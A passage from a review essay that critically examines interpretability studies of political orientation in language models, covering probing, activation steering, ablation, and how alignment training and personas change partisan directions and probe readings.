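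GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay from 1 to 7. To check these ratings, Kim and colleagues had ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rate 21 of the essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the average of the human ratings, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical ratings). But all 21 essays came from Llama, so the check doesn't cover the other two models. In the rating prompt, 7 means strongly liberal, but in the results higher numbers mean more conservative text, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale before analysing the ratings.

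When 64 or more attention heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength and political slant was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering strength therefore accounted for about 37%, 16% and 15% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the remaining variation must come from differences between the issues, so steering may have a more regular effect on any single issue than it does across all of them. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. The correlations were smaller but still positive on free speech and trust in science.

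Among the Llama essays that Kim and colleagues print, the one written at a steering strength of 20 supports merit-based immigration and rejects "socialism or globalism". The one written at −20 condemns the injustices of the immigration system. On same-sex marriage, the unsteered statement already supports a right to marry, and steering left hardly changes it. The statement steered right contradicts itself by first saying that everyone should be able to marry the person they choose, regardless of gender, and then defining marriage as between a man and a woman.

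Kim and colleagues also gave Llama factual summaries of two events from after its training data ended, a law on nuclear energy (the ADVANCE Act) and the 2023 strike by US car workers. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470 over 21 essays each, both narrowly statistically significant. The model supported the Act for environmental reasons when steered left and stressed dependence on Russia and China when steered right. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures liberals' and conservatives' different reasons for supporting the same law. But the unsteered essay already gives both reasons, so steering only had to change the emphasis.

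Most of the effect in Llama came from the first two thirds of the network. Steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, compared with −0.022 for layers 22 to 32. Yet a head in layer 26 is the seventh-best predictor of ideology in the whole model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.840. A probe can therefore predict political orientation from late heads even though steering them does not change the slant of the text. There may be too few layers left after these heads to act on the change. There may also have been fewer late heads to steer.

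This could help explain why the other two models responded less. Five of Vicuna's ten best heads are in layer 22 or above, compared with two of Mistral's and one of Llama's.

### Neutral rewrites and invented quotations

Zhang's conference paper tested whether the same kind of direction affects other tasks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the voices of House members, on subjects such as abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Zhang then asked Llama-2 to rewrite each one neutrally. GPT-5 judged more of the rewrites left-leaning when he steered at −30, and more right-leaning at 30. When rewriting a sentence about respecting transgender students' privacy, Llama-2 added the phrase "systemic oppression" when steered left and produced incoherent text when steered right.

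In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered Llama 3.1 at layer 18, using the probe she had trained on congressional tweets. She had the model complete 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues while steering it left, steering it right, and ablating the probe's direction. The table summarizes the five example prompts she prints.

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
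| Medicare for All would | insure everyone more fairly and effectively | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" | be a step back for patients and doctors |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise earnings for 41 million workers | cost the average family $1,200 a year | help low-paid workers but might cost jobs |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be "reckless" | raise costs for people who are already ill | cause a public health crisis |
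| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a "grave threat" to democracy | "a power grab by Trump" | a disaster for democracy |
| Bernie Sanders represents | the party's progressive wing | the radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

Tam reports "systematic and predictable changes" across the 150 prompts but describes them without scores or counts. In the five examples, the stance reverses as expected on Medicare and the minimum wage, and the tone changes on Sanders. Both Obamacare completions oppose repeal, but Tam counts them as a change of register because one quotes a politician and the other cites medical associations. On the Supreme Court, the results are the opposite of what was expected. The model opposes adding justices when steered left, and when steered right it blames Trump and then explains that a larger court would be constitutional.

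Raters who don't know which way the model was pushed could score all 150 sets to find out how typical these examples are. They would also need the unsteered completions, which her table leaves out. Without them, a reader can't tell which of the two pushes changed the model's usual answer.

Tam is most concerned that the steered model generates false statements and attributes them to real people. When steered right, it attributes to Representative Mo Brooks a prediction that taxes would rise 20 to 30% under Medicare for All. It attributes the "grave threat" remark to Barack Obama at a fundraiser when steered left. Tam could not trace either statement to anything Brooks or Obama had said. She argues that the direction must contain information about who speaks for each side, since the model tends to attribute statements to a suitable speaker.

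However, the *ablated* completion about the Supreme Court also includes an invented byline for a real commentator, even though ablation is supposed to remove the partisan component. Llama may fabricate sources whenever it continues this kind of sentence. If so, steering might change whom it quotes without making fabrication more likely. A count of invented quotations in unsteered completions would settle this question.

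### Judging bias and choosing a candidate

Zhang also asked three models whether each of the 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative when he steered it left, and most of them liberal when he steered it right. His explanation is that steering shifts the model's own position and the model labels statements relative to that position, much as a person on the far left may see a centrist as right-wing.

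A small formula shows why another model could do the opposite. Suppose the model compares a statement's position $s$ with its own standpoint $m$, where higher numbers are more conservative. A push of strength $\alpha$ may move both, the statement by $a\alpha$ and the standpoint by $b\alpha$. The model then judges the statement to be at

$$(s + a\alpha) - (m + b\alpha) = (s - m) + (a - b)\,\alpha$$

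Steering to the right makes statements look more liberal if it moves the standpoint more than the statement, as in Llama-2. If it moves the statement more, they look more conservative, as they often did in Llama 3.1. Zhang suggests that Llama 3.1 represents ideology and the perception of bias on the same axis.

The model's answer begins with "The statement is", so steering along a conservative direction might just make "conservative" a more likely next word. If the effect disappeared when the possible answers were "A" and "B", steering would have been affecting the word rather than the model's judgement.

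Zhang measured the effect by the correlation between the strength of the push and the average label. Negative values in the table mean that pushing left produced more conservative labels. (The numerical coding that he describes implies the opposite, but his caption and his diagram of Llama-2's labels both support this reading.)

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
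| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

These correlations are strong, but each is computed from only seven points, one for each strength, and each point averages 240 labels, which removes most of the noise. The correlation therefore shows how steadily the average moves but almost nothing about how far. If the average rose by 0.01 at every step, on a scale from −2 to 2, the correlation would be exactly 1. The total change would be 0.06, which could come from about seven of the 240 statements moving from neutral to liberal.

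With seven points, a correlation also needs an absolute value above about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All the significant values for Llama-2 and Qwen are negative, and all those for Llama 3.1 are positive. The two changes of sign, −0.55 and 0.35, may be noise. The effect on Llama-2 is clearly large with 32 heads, because Zhang's diagram shows most labels flipping between the two extremes. He has no such diagram for the other two models.

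In a third task, Zhang asked the models whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and asked the same about a conservative, using 40 wordings. He kept the steering strength within ±20 because ±30 often produced unreadable text. With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen hardly moved, and Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when he steered it to the right.

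Zhang concludes that the model's vote depends partly on something other than the direction he steered, and that training the model to give acceptable answers may also make its vote harder to steer. The persona in the question may also leave steering little to change, because anyone who follows American politics knows how a liberal would vote, whatever their own views.

Llama-2's behaviour is harder to explain, because the same kind of steering that makes its writing more conservative also makes it label statements liberal and vote for Biden. Experimenters evidently can't assume that a direction will affect one task the way it affects another.

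### The Political Compass in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the Political Compass to measure the effect of steering. The test gives an economic score and a social score based on whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements. The researchers computed mean-difference directions from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, and added them to 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. At a strength of 25, the scores in English moved in the intended direction with all 11 wordings of the questions.

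The same English-derived directions also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This is some evidence that the model uses similar directions across languages, though steering also increased refusals and irrelevant answers. The table gives the average number of such answers out of 62.

| Language | No steering | Pushed conservative, strength 25 | Pushed liberal, strength 25 |
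| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the model towards liberal answers in Turkish, it stopped answering more than half of the test statements. The score then depends on which statements the model still answers and how the scoring treats missing answers, so it can move without any change in political orientation. The English and Slovenian results are much better evidence because the model still answers nearly all the statements in those languages.

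A multiple-choice test can still mislead. A vector that made the model more likely to agree with any statement would also change the scores, unless agreement with left-wing and right-wing statements cancelled out. Counting how often the steered model agrees with each kind of statement would show whether this had happened.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to use steering to reduce political bias in 7-billion-parameter models from Mistral and DeepSeek. A vector combined from five layers reduced their measure of social bias by about half in English but their measure of economic bias by less than 5%. Vectors for single layers reduced economic bias by up to 30% but hardly reduced social bias.

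The main measure counts keywords, such as "equality" for progressives and "traditional" for conservatives. An attack on equality therefore counts as progressive. A text with none of the keywords counts as unbiased, so steering that only made the model's output vaguer would look like a success.

### How hard the pushes are

Gurgurov and colleagues measure steering strength in standard deviations of a head's normal variation along the direction, so a strength of 25 moves the head's output by 25 standard deviations. Their best probe was 90% accurate. If liberal and conservative texts follow two bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two groups would be about 2.6 standard deviations apart. A strength of 25 would then be roughly ten times the distance between a typical liberal text and a typical conservative one, and they apply it to a quarter of the model's heads at once.

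Tam's pushes, at 15 to 30% of the activation's length, also seem large. If activations were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the part along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the length, or 1.6%, and her smallest push would be about ten times that. This is only a rough guide because real activations are far from evenly spread, but the actual figure would be easy to measure.

Strong steering may put a model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. When Kim and colleagues steered their three models at strengths beyond 30 in either direction, GPT-4o rated fewer than 40% of each model's essays as coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion ended by repeating the words "or are not able to work".

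Signs of damage appear well inside that limit. Llama's essay on immigration at a strength of 20 contains the non-word "enforled", and its opinion of the car workers' strike is a single sentence. On gun control and climate change, the models wrote much less when pushed right than when pushed left. Kim and colleagues suggest this may reflect how liberals and conservatives argue. But Zhang found that pushing right often made the rewrites less fluent, so the shorter statements may just be another sign of damage. The models' unsteered writing leans liberal, so a push to the right takes them further from what they normally write.

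Large pushes can also affect answers to questions that aren't about politics. When Tam asked what the American Dream means today, pushing left produced text about Ta-Nehisi Coates and the treatment of people of color, and pushing right produced text about a conservative radio programme. When she asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right. She reports no effect on questions about which car to buy or how to power a home, and infers that the partisan representation "activates selectively" on culturally loaded prompts.

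But Tam added the vector on every prompt, so any selectivity must lie in how the later layers respond to it. The answers about cars were also quite different. When steered left, the model recommended a Honda CR-V, and when steered right, it put a Tesla and a Toyota Prius first. That isn't the expected partisan pattern, if it is partisan at all. If two completions can differ this much for no political reason, we need many completions for each prompt before concluding that a list of cities reflects politics.

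### Random directions

Kim and colleagues, Zhang and Tam do not report comparing their political directions with equally strong pushes in random ones. The comparison is needed because almost any vector will shift the average slant of the text a little one way when added and the other way when subtracted. Damage alone would hardly produce these opposite shifts, but they don't show that a direction is specifically political. That depends on how many random vectors shift the slant as much as the political one does.

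Steering a model in a random direction can noticeably change its output. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models towards "unknown" while they answered factual questions. On questions where the models had been wrong and inconsistent, this raised the rate of declining to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions, scaled to change the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The "unknown" direction had a larger effect in all three models, but in the second, random directions raised the rate nearly a third as much.

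In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered models on several tasks with random directions and even single neurons, though generally less well than with directions from probes. Their method calculates the steering strength at each token and layer from the activation there, using a second vector trained on about ten examples of the desired output. The result shows that a direction can steer a model successfully without representing the concept. It doesn't show that a random direction added at a fixed strength would make an essay conservative, because the training can supply much of what a random direction lacks.

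### The best probe and the best steering direction

Kim and colleagues, Zhang and Tam steered with their probes' weights, while Gurgurov and colleagues used the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared these two kinds of direction, together with a range of directions between them. They calculated

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The direction corrects strongly for correlated noise when $\lambda$ is small and approaches the direction of the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows.

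The steering experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in three instruct models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A direction could seem better at steering just because it disturbs the model more, so the experiments compared all directions at an equal side effect, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

The best probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean-difference direction. But on truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference. On sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to find the direction resembled the prompts used for steering.

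Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, for both concepts in all three models. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though neither concept was political orientation.

The earlier example with two entries helps explain the result. The best probe there was (1, −1.9), which uses the second entry only to cancel noise. As a steering vector, it changes the second entry, which has nothing to do with party, almost twice as much as the first. The mean difference, (1, 0), changes only the entry in which the parties differ.

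Tam steered with her probe, which also identified party far better than the mean difference did. Some of her odder completions could therefore come from the part of the probe's vector that cancels noise, and the mean difference might shift the model's stance with fewer side effects. She could test this by repeating the 150 prompts with both directions, scaled to produce equal side effects. The prediction may not hold, because Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula instead of training logistic probes as Tam did.

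### Removing the direction

Ablation avoids the problem of enormous pushes because it only removes what was already there. Tam's ablations had mixed results. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a neutral description and the one about the minimum wage was balanced, but the one about Medicare for All remained recognisably conservative and the one about Obamacare remained liberal. Tam describes the completion about the Supreme Court as left-leaning, although the text she prints opposes adding justices.

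Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean. The model's bias may be spread throughout its weights, partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or later layers may rebuild the signal from information elsewhere in the activations. Her choice of direction could also be responsible. Deleting a probe's direction can leave most of the difference between the parties in place, and a component of zero along that direction is not necessarily the political centre.

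In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used a more thorough method on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the probe's direction, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect the property. Then they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting words. Since deleting anything does some harm, they compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much worse the model's predictions became when that property was removed.

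A researcher could run the same test on party in Llama 3.1 by deleting all linearly readable information about party, then measuring how well the model predicts the next words of congressional speeches and of recipes. If predictions got much worse for the speeches than for the recipes, and worse than they did for the speeches after random deletions, that would be evidence that the model normally uses the information. This tests use much more directly than showing that a large push along the party direction changes an essay. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the deleted directions may also contain information about topics that are common in politics.

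### Directions that the model does not normally use

Steering can succeed along a direction that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen, based on a study of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies the component along a direction from one run of the model into another.

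Suppose a model's activations have two entries. The first is 1 for conservative text and −1 for liberal text, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for all normal text, but a positive value would make the later layers produce more conservative text. The direction halfway between the two is $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

A probe along $v$ separates liberal from conservative text perfectly because the first entry differs between them. Copying the conservative component along $v$ into a liberal activation changes it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the change in the second entry makes the model's output more conservative. The direction passes the two tests for unrelated reasons, although the model never uses it.

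Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in a reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since it would also reject explanations that are intuitive and correct. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree about how much such illusions matter in real models, but the example shows that successfully reading information from a direction and changing the output by intervening on it does not prove that the model uses that direction.

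In this example, the mean difference is (2, 0), so steering with it would have no effect, which would reveal the illusion. That is another reason to repeat the political experiments with mean-difference directions, preferably using pushes no larger than the gap between real liberal and conservative texts. Even along the mean difference, a push of 25 standard deviations could trigger responses in the later layers that ordinary text never triggers.

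### Steering compared with prompting

Someone who only wants conservative text from a model can ask for it. In *AxBench* (2025), which compares ways of controlling a model's output over many concepts, prompting outperformed all the steering methods. Similarly, in Zhang's voting experiment, the words "as a liberal" determined the answer almost regardless of steering. Steering can be informative about a model's internals without outperforming prompting, but a prompt can show what steering strength is realistic.

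An experimenter could ask the model to write essays as a conservative, measure how far the instruction moves its activations along the political direction, and then remove the instruction and shift the activations by the same distance. If the steered essays were about as conservative as the prompted ones, the direction would account for most of the instruction's effect. If steering barely changed the essays, the instruction would have to work mainly through other changes in the activations, even if a shift ten times as large could still make the essays conservative.

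## The same direction before and after alignment training, and under personas

A probe's weights stay fixed when a model is trained further or told to adopt a persona, but the model's activations can change a lot, so the same score may mean something different. Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B test this for political orientation. One applies a partisan direction found in the instruct model to the base model, and the other prompts the instruct model to answer as a liberal or as a conservative.

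### Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Meta made the instruct version of Llama 3.1 by training the base model further, over several rounds, on example answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) calls this alignment training and asks what it did to the partisan direction she had found by using a probe on congressional tweets.

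She wrote 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, on contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. She gave each prompt to both models, recorded the activation at layer 18, and scored it by taking its dot product with the probe's weights. Higher scores are more Republican.

| | Base model | Instruct model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
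| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model's scores span 1.753, while the instruct model's span only 0.399. The base model's highest score is for a sentence about what the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, promotes, and the model completes it as if it were the Foundation. Its lowest score is for a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, which the model completes using "we". The instruct model describes both organisations from the outside and lists what they do. The base model describes access to abortion as a right, while the instruct model describes abortion as a complex topic and gives arguments for and against.

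Three of the prompts that Tam quotes (Heritage, the ACLU and abortion) account for about 44% of the variance in the base model's scores. Without them, the standard deviation would be about 0.18, still more than twice the instruct model's, so these three prompts alone don't explain the narrowing.

Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output. On this view, anything that reconnects the two, such as the model's inference about its user's party, could bring partisan text back.

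The weak point is that she trained the probe only on the instruct model. She concedes in a footnote that the base model's scores therefore shouldn't be read as partisan. But the claim that training left the structure in place requires evidence that the base model already had it, along roughly the same direction. Training a probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets would supply that evidence.

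Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using the same pair of models among others. They computed a direction for each concept separately in each model. The truthfulness directions were very similar, and the base model's worked well when used to intervene on the instruct model. The refusal directions differed, and the base model's had only a limited effect in the instruct model, although the instruct model's worked in the base model. Party could behave like either concept. The refusal result is also a warning for Tam's design, because a direction taken from an instruct model can work in the base model without being the direction that the base model's own activations would give.

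### What the chat format could explain

Instruct models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. If Tam used this format for the instruct model and plain text for the base model, differences between their scores could come from the format as well as the training. She doesn't say whether she did this, or which token's activations she read.

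Her examples suggest that she used it. The base model continues the unfinished sentence, writing that Medicare for All "would" be a disaster. The instruct model starts with a definition of Medicare for All, as an assistant replying to a message would. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the same instruct model picked up the same kind of sentence in the middle, with quotations and bylines, as if continuing a web page.

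Suppose she also read the last token, as she did for the tweets. In the chat format, all 84 prompts end in the same markers, so every activation from the instruct model would come from the same token. The base model's activations would come from whatever word ended each prompt. Because the residual stream starts from the token's own vector, activations at the same final token have a good deal in common whatever the prompt's content. The instruct scores would then be close together, and all shifted by a similar amount, even if alignment training had not changed the partisan direction.

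Running both models on both formats would separate the two explanations. If the instruct model's scores stayed narrow on plain text, training would be responsible. If the base model's scores also became narrow in the chat format, the format would be responsible. Another check would be to average the activations over the words of the prompt, without the markers.

The balanced *text* is a separate matter. Training clearly taught the model to answer this way in a conversation, whatever the scores do.

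### Why neutral text scores as Republican

Democrats' tweets average −0.086 on Tam's scale and Republicans' tweets average 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097. If the Republican scores follow a bell curve, the instruct model's average of 0.169 is higher than about four fifths of them. Yet the answers are neutral, and even the steak prompt gets a positive score.

Tam looks for the cause with the sparse autoencoder that she had trained on the tweets. It splits each score into a constant, a contribution from each of the 64 active features, and an error:

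$$h \cdot \hat\omega = b_d \cdot \hat\omega + \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat\omega) + \varepsilon \cdot \hat\omega$$

Here $\hat\omega$ is the probe direction, $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, $d_i$ is that feature's direction, and $b_d$ is a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. On average, the constant contributes 0.114 (68% of the total), the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. Tam attributes the constant to where congressional tweets fall along the axis.

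That can't be right if the tweets and prompts are on the same scale, because the average tweet must fall between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, and 0.114 is above both. More importantly, the autoencoder adds the same constant when it reconstructs a tweet, so the constant can't explain why the prompts score higher than the tweets. The difference has to come from the features and the error, which together must average between −0.200 and −0.034 for the tweets but come to about 0.055 for the prompts.

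Perhaps Tam centred the tweet scores but not the prompt scores. If so, 0.169 and 0.080 aren't comparable, and the difference between them needs no explanation. Her figures do seem to be on more than one scale. A push of 6 along feature 32143 raises the score by 0.44, or about 0.073 per unit, but the decomposition uses 0.027 per unit.

In Tam's explanation, feature 32143 makes the largest contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts and accounts for 79% of the features' net contribution. The tweets that activate it most use numbered items, cited statistics and formal investigative language, and cover subjects from border security to civil rights. Eighteen of these tweets are Republican and two are Democratic. Tam infers that alignment training taught the model a formal style that happens to be more common among Republicans in this collection of tweets.

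The same problem appeared in the example with five speakers, where the direction classified a very formal liberal as a conservative. A probe trained on tweets can rely on style, because style helped predict party in those tweets. This error affects only some tweets, but on a new type of text that is formal throughout, it shifts every score the same way, and zero no longer means "between the parties". Differences in score between prompts might still carry political information.

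However, the feature contributes only about 0.03 of the 0.169 offset, so this one measure of style leaves most of it unexplained. The shared chat markers might account for more.

### Features that read zero

Tam had identified five features with recognisably partisan tweets, such as one for attacks on the Biden administration and one for progressive advocacy. In the base model, some of them were occasionally active. The anti-Biden feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and a social justice feature was active on six prompts, including prompts about abortion and the ACLU but also about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the instruct model, all five features were exactly zero on all 84 prompts.

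A feature can respond and still read exactly zero, because this type of autoencoder keeps only the 64 largest activations and sets the other 32,704 to zero. The values before this cut-off would show whether the political features had disappeared or had only been crowded out of the top 64 by others.

The features also have little activity in the base model for training to remove. Tam gives seven cases for the two features she describes in detail, and three of them are consumer questions. An average feature is active on about one tweet in 500, so zeros on 84 prompts aren't surprising.

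Across all the prompts, the instruct model used 244 different features and the base model used 706. On a typical prompt, each model used 64 features, and only 18 of them were the same in both. Alignment training could have caused these differences, but so could ending every prompt with the same markers.

### Disconnected, or harder to move

To test whether these directions still affect output after alignment training, Tam steered the base and instruct models along two of the policy features, three style features, and the full probe direction, at five strengths on 12 prompts. At the greatest strength, steering often changed the base model's text, but the instruct model's text stayed balanced. For example, steering along the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model still described what they are designed to promote.

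That is the clearest of her printed examples. The two that push the base model towards progressive advocacy show a much smaller effect. Without steering, the model's output already described the diversity programmes as a good idea and abortion as a right. With steering, the output described the programmes as a moral imperative and abortion again as a right, and added that a ban on federal funding for abortion hurts poorer people.

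Tam also argues that the instruct model's representations still move, because the partisan score shifts by the same amount in both models. But adding a vector to an activation changes its dot product with the probe by the same amount in any model, so equal shifts can't show that training preserved a political representation.

Steering results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the later layers can no longer turn the direction into text. In her earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering this same model along the full direction at layer 18 reversed its stance on Medicare and the minimum wage. Kim and colleagues also successfully steered three chat models.

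Differences between Tam's two experiments could explain why their results seem to conflict. The first experiment pushed along the whole direction, while the second, in the examples she prints, pushed along single features. A push of 6 along the anti-Biden feature moves the partisan score by 1.46, about an eighth as far as the same push along the full direction. The first experiment also seems to have used plain text, and a model may be easier to steer when it is continuing a web page than when it is answering a user. The second experiment included the full direction as a control, but Tam reports only how far it moved the scores, which is fixed in advance. She does not report what the instruct model wrote, which would be the most direct test of her claim.

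For now, "less responsive" describes the evidence better than "disconnected". An experimenter could test this by steering both models along the full direction with increasing strength, in the same format, and plotting the slant of the text. If the instruct model were only less responsive, its curve would match the base model's but be shifted towards stronger steering, whereas if the direction were disconnected, steering would leave the slant unchanged until the text broke down.

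### How a persona rearranges words

Alignment training changes a model's weights, while a persona changes only the text before the question. Both can change the model's activations along a political direction.

Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". They also ran two comparison conditions, one asking for a helpful AI assistant and one with no instruction. In each condition they asked the model five questions about each of 9,493 common words, such as what comes to mind on hearing the word, and averaged the activations at the end of the questions. They rebuilt 33 axes for each condition, including liberal–conservative and good–bad, and calculated where each word fell on them.

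With no instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (r = 0.02). The assistant prompt produced a weak correlation (r = 0.21). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (r = 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (r = 0.79).

The angles between the axes changed in the same way. The cosine between the liberal and good directions was 0.39 under the liberal persona and −0.47 under the conservative one, so pushing towards "conservative" also pushes towards "good" under the conservative persona and towards "bad" under the liberal one. The relation between "conservative" and "us" changed even more. Other changes were less obviously partisan. The conservative persona brought "hard" closer to "strong" and "good", and the liberal persona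 brought "collective" closer to "strong" and "successful".

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated this with seven more instruct models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In each model, for each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal persona. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models, so the pattern isn't specific to Llama 3.1 8B. Few other findings in this field extend well beyond small models.

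They also checked whether the change resembles the difference between actual liberal and conservative writing. They trained separate word embeddings on about 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and campaign emails from each side, and built the same axes in both sets of embeddings. The liberal-minus-conservative differences in the embeddings correlated with those in the language models at 0.64 on average.

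The match is impressive for two such different methods, but much of the correlation could come from the 32 of 528 pairs that involve the liberal–conservative axis. In that case, the models and the embeddings would mostly share a pattern of each side praising itself. This axis changes far more than any other. Its cosines with "us", "good", "successful", "strong" and "wise" shift by 0.76 to 1.00, while the average pair in Llama shifts by about 0.10. Recomputing the correlation without the 32 pairs would show how much remains. Kozlowski and colleagues also chose the embedding settings after trying several.

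The activations come from the end of the question, just before the model answers, so some of the change may reflect the reply the model is about to give under the persona rather than how it represents the word. Averaging over all the tokens after the system prompt instead gave nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95), but the differences were about half as large.

The new angles between the axes predict the model's behaviour. Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis while it rated words on another, then correlated the size of the resulting shifts in its ratings with the cosines between the axes.

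| Cosines taken from | Spillovers under liberal persona | Spillovers under conservative persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| The helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| The same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Each persona's own geometry predicts the spillovers best, but even the opposite persona's does fairly well, because most relations between words, such as the closeness of "kind" to "good", don't change with the persona. In a stronger test, changes in the cosines predicted changes in the spillovers, with a correlation of 0.69 across 1,056 combinations. An experimenter who measures the side effects of political steering in an assistant therefore can't assume they will be the same once the model has a persona.

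### Truth and morality under a persona

In those experiments, the researchers rebuilt the axes for each persona. Someone monitoring a model would more likely train a probe once and keep using it. To test that case, Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial material, with no persona. The truth examples include a true statement that the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* is science fiction and a false one that it is a romantic comedy. The moral examples include calling in sick honestly and lying about being sick.

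The study used three kinds of probe: logistic regression on the full activation, logistic regression on eight autoencoder features, and a combination of vectors for hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "incorrect". With no persona, all three correctly classified 94 to 99% of new statements about facts and roughly 99% of actions. The political personas barely changed these results, except that the autoencoder probe for truth fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

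On contested subjects, the same probes' outputs changed with the persona. The test set had 360 claims on topics such as election integrity and climate change, and 300 actions related to topics such as abortion and gun ownership, half of them chosen as typical of each side. For liberal claims, the full-activation probe's median probability of "true" was 98% under the liberal persona, while all three probes' medians were below 50% under the conservative persona. For actions that conservatives typically defend, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

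A probable reason is that the training examples didn't distinguish truth from what the speaker would affirm. Liberals and conservatives agree that *2001* is science fiction, so a probe that detected only what the speaker would affirm would still classify the training examples correctly. On contested claims, where the two can differ, the probes' ratings match what the speaker would affirm, even when a persona departs from its party's usual position. For example, Llama rarely denies climate change when it plays a conservative, and the probes tend to rate such denials as untrue under that persona too.

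With no persona, the model tended to endorse the liberal positions and challenge the conservative ones, and the probe readings again matched its answers. This is hard to reconcile with the neutral answers in *The Neutral Mask*. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a choice, but Kozlowski and colleagues gave the same model questions and requests, and collected open answers as well as yes-or-no ones. The wording may matter more than the freedom to hedge, since asking whether a claim is true invites a verdict more than an unfinished sentence does. Some of the lean may also reflect accuracy, because several of the conservative claims, such as the claim of massive fraud in the 2020 election, are false.

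Adding Tam's offset of 0.169 to every score would keep the statements in the same order, and subtracting it would restore the original scores. Under a persona, the scores of liberal and conservative claims move in opposite directions, so subtracting a constant cannot restore them.

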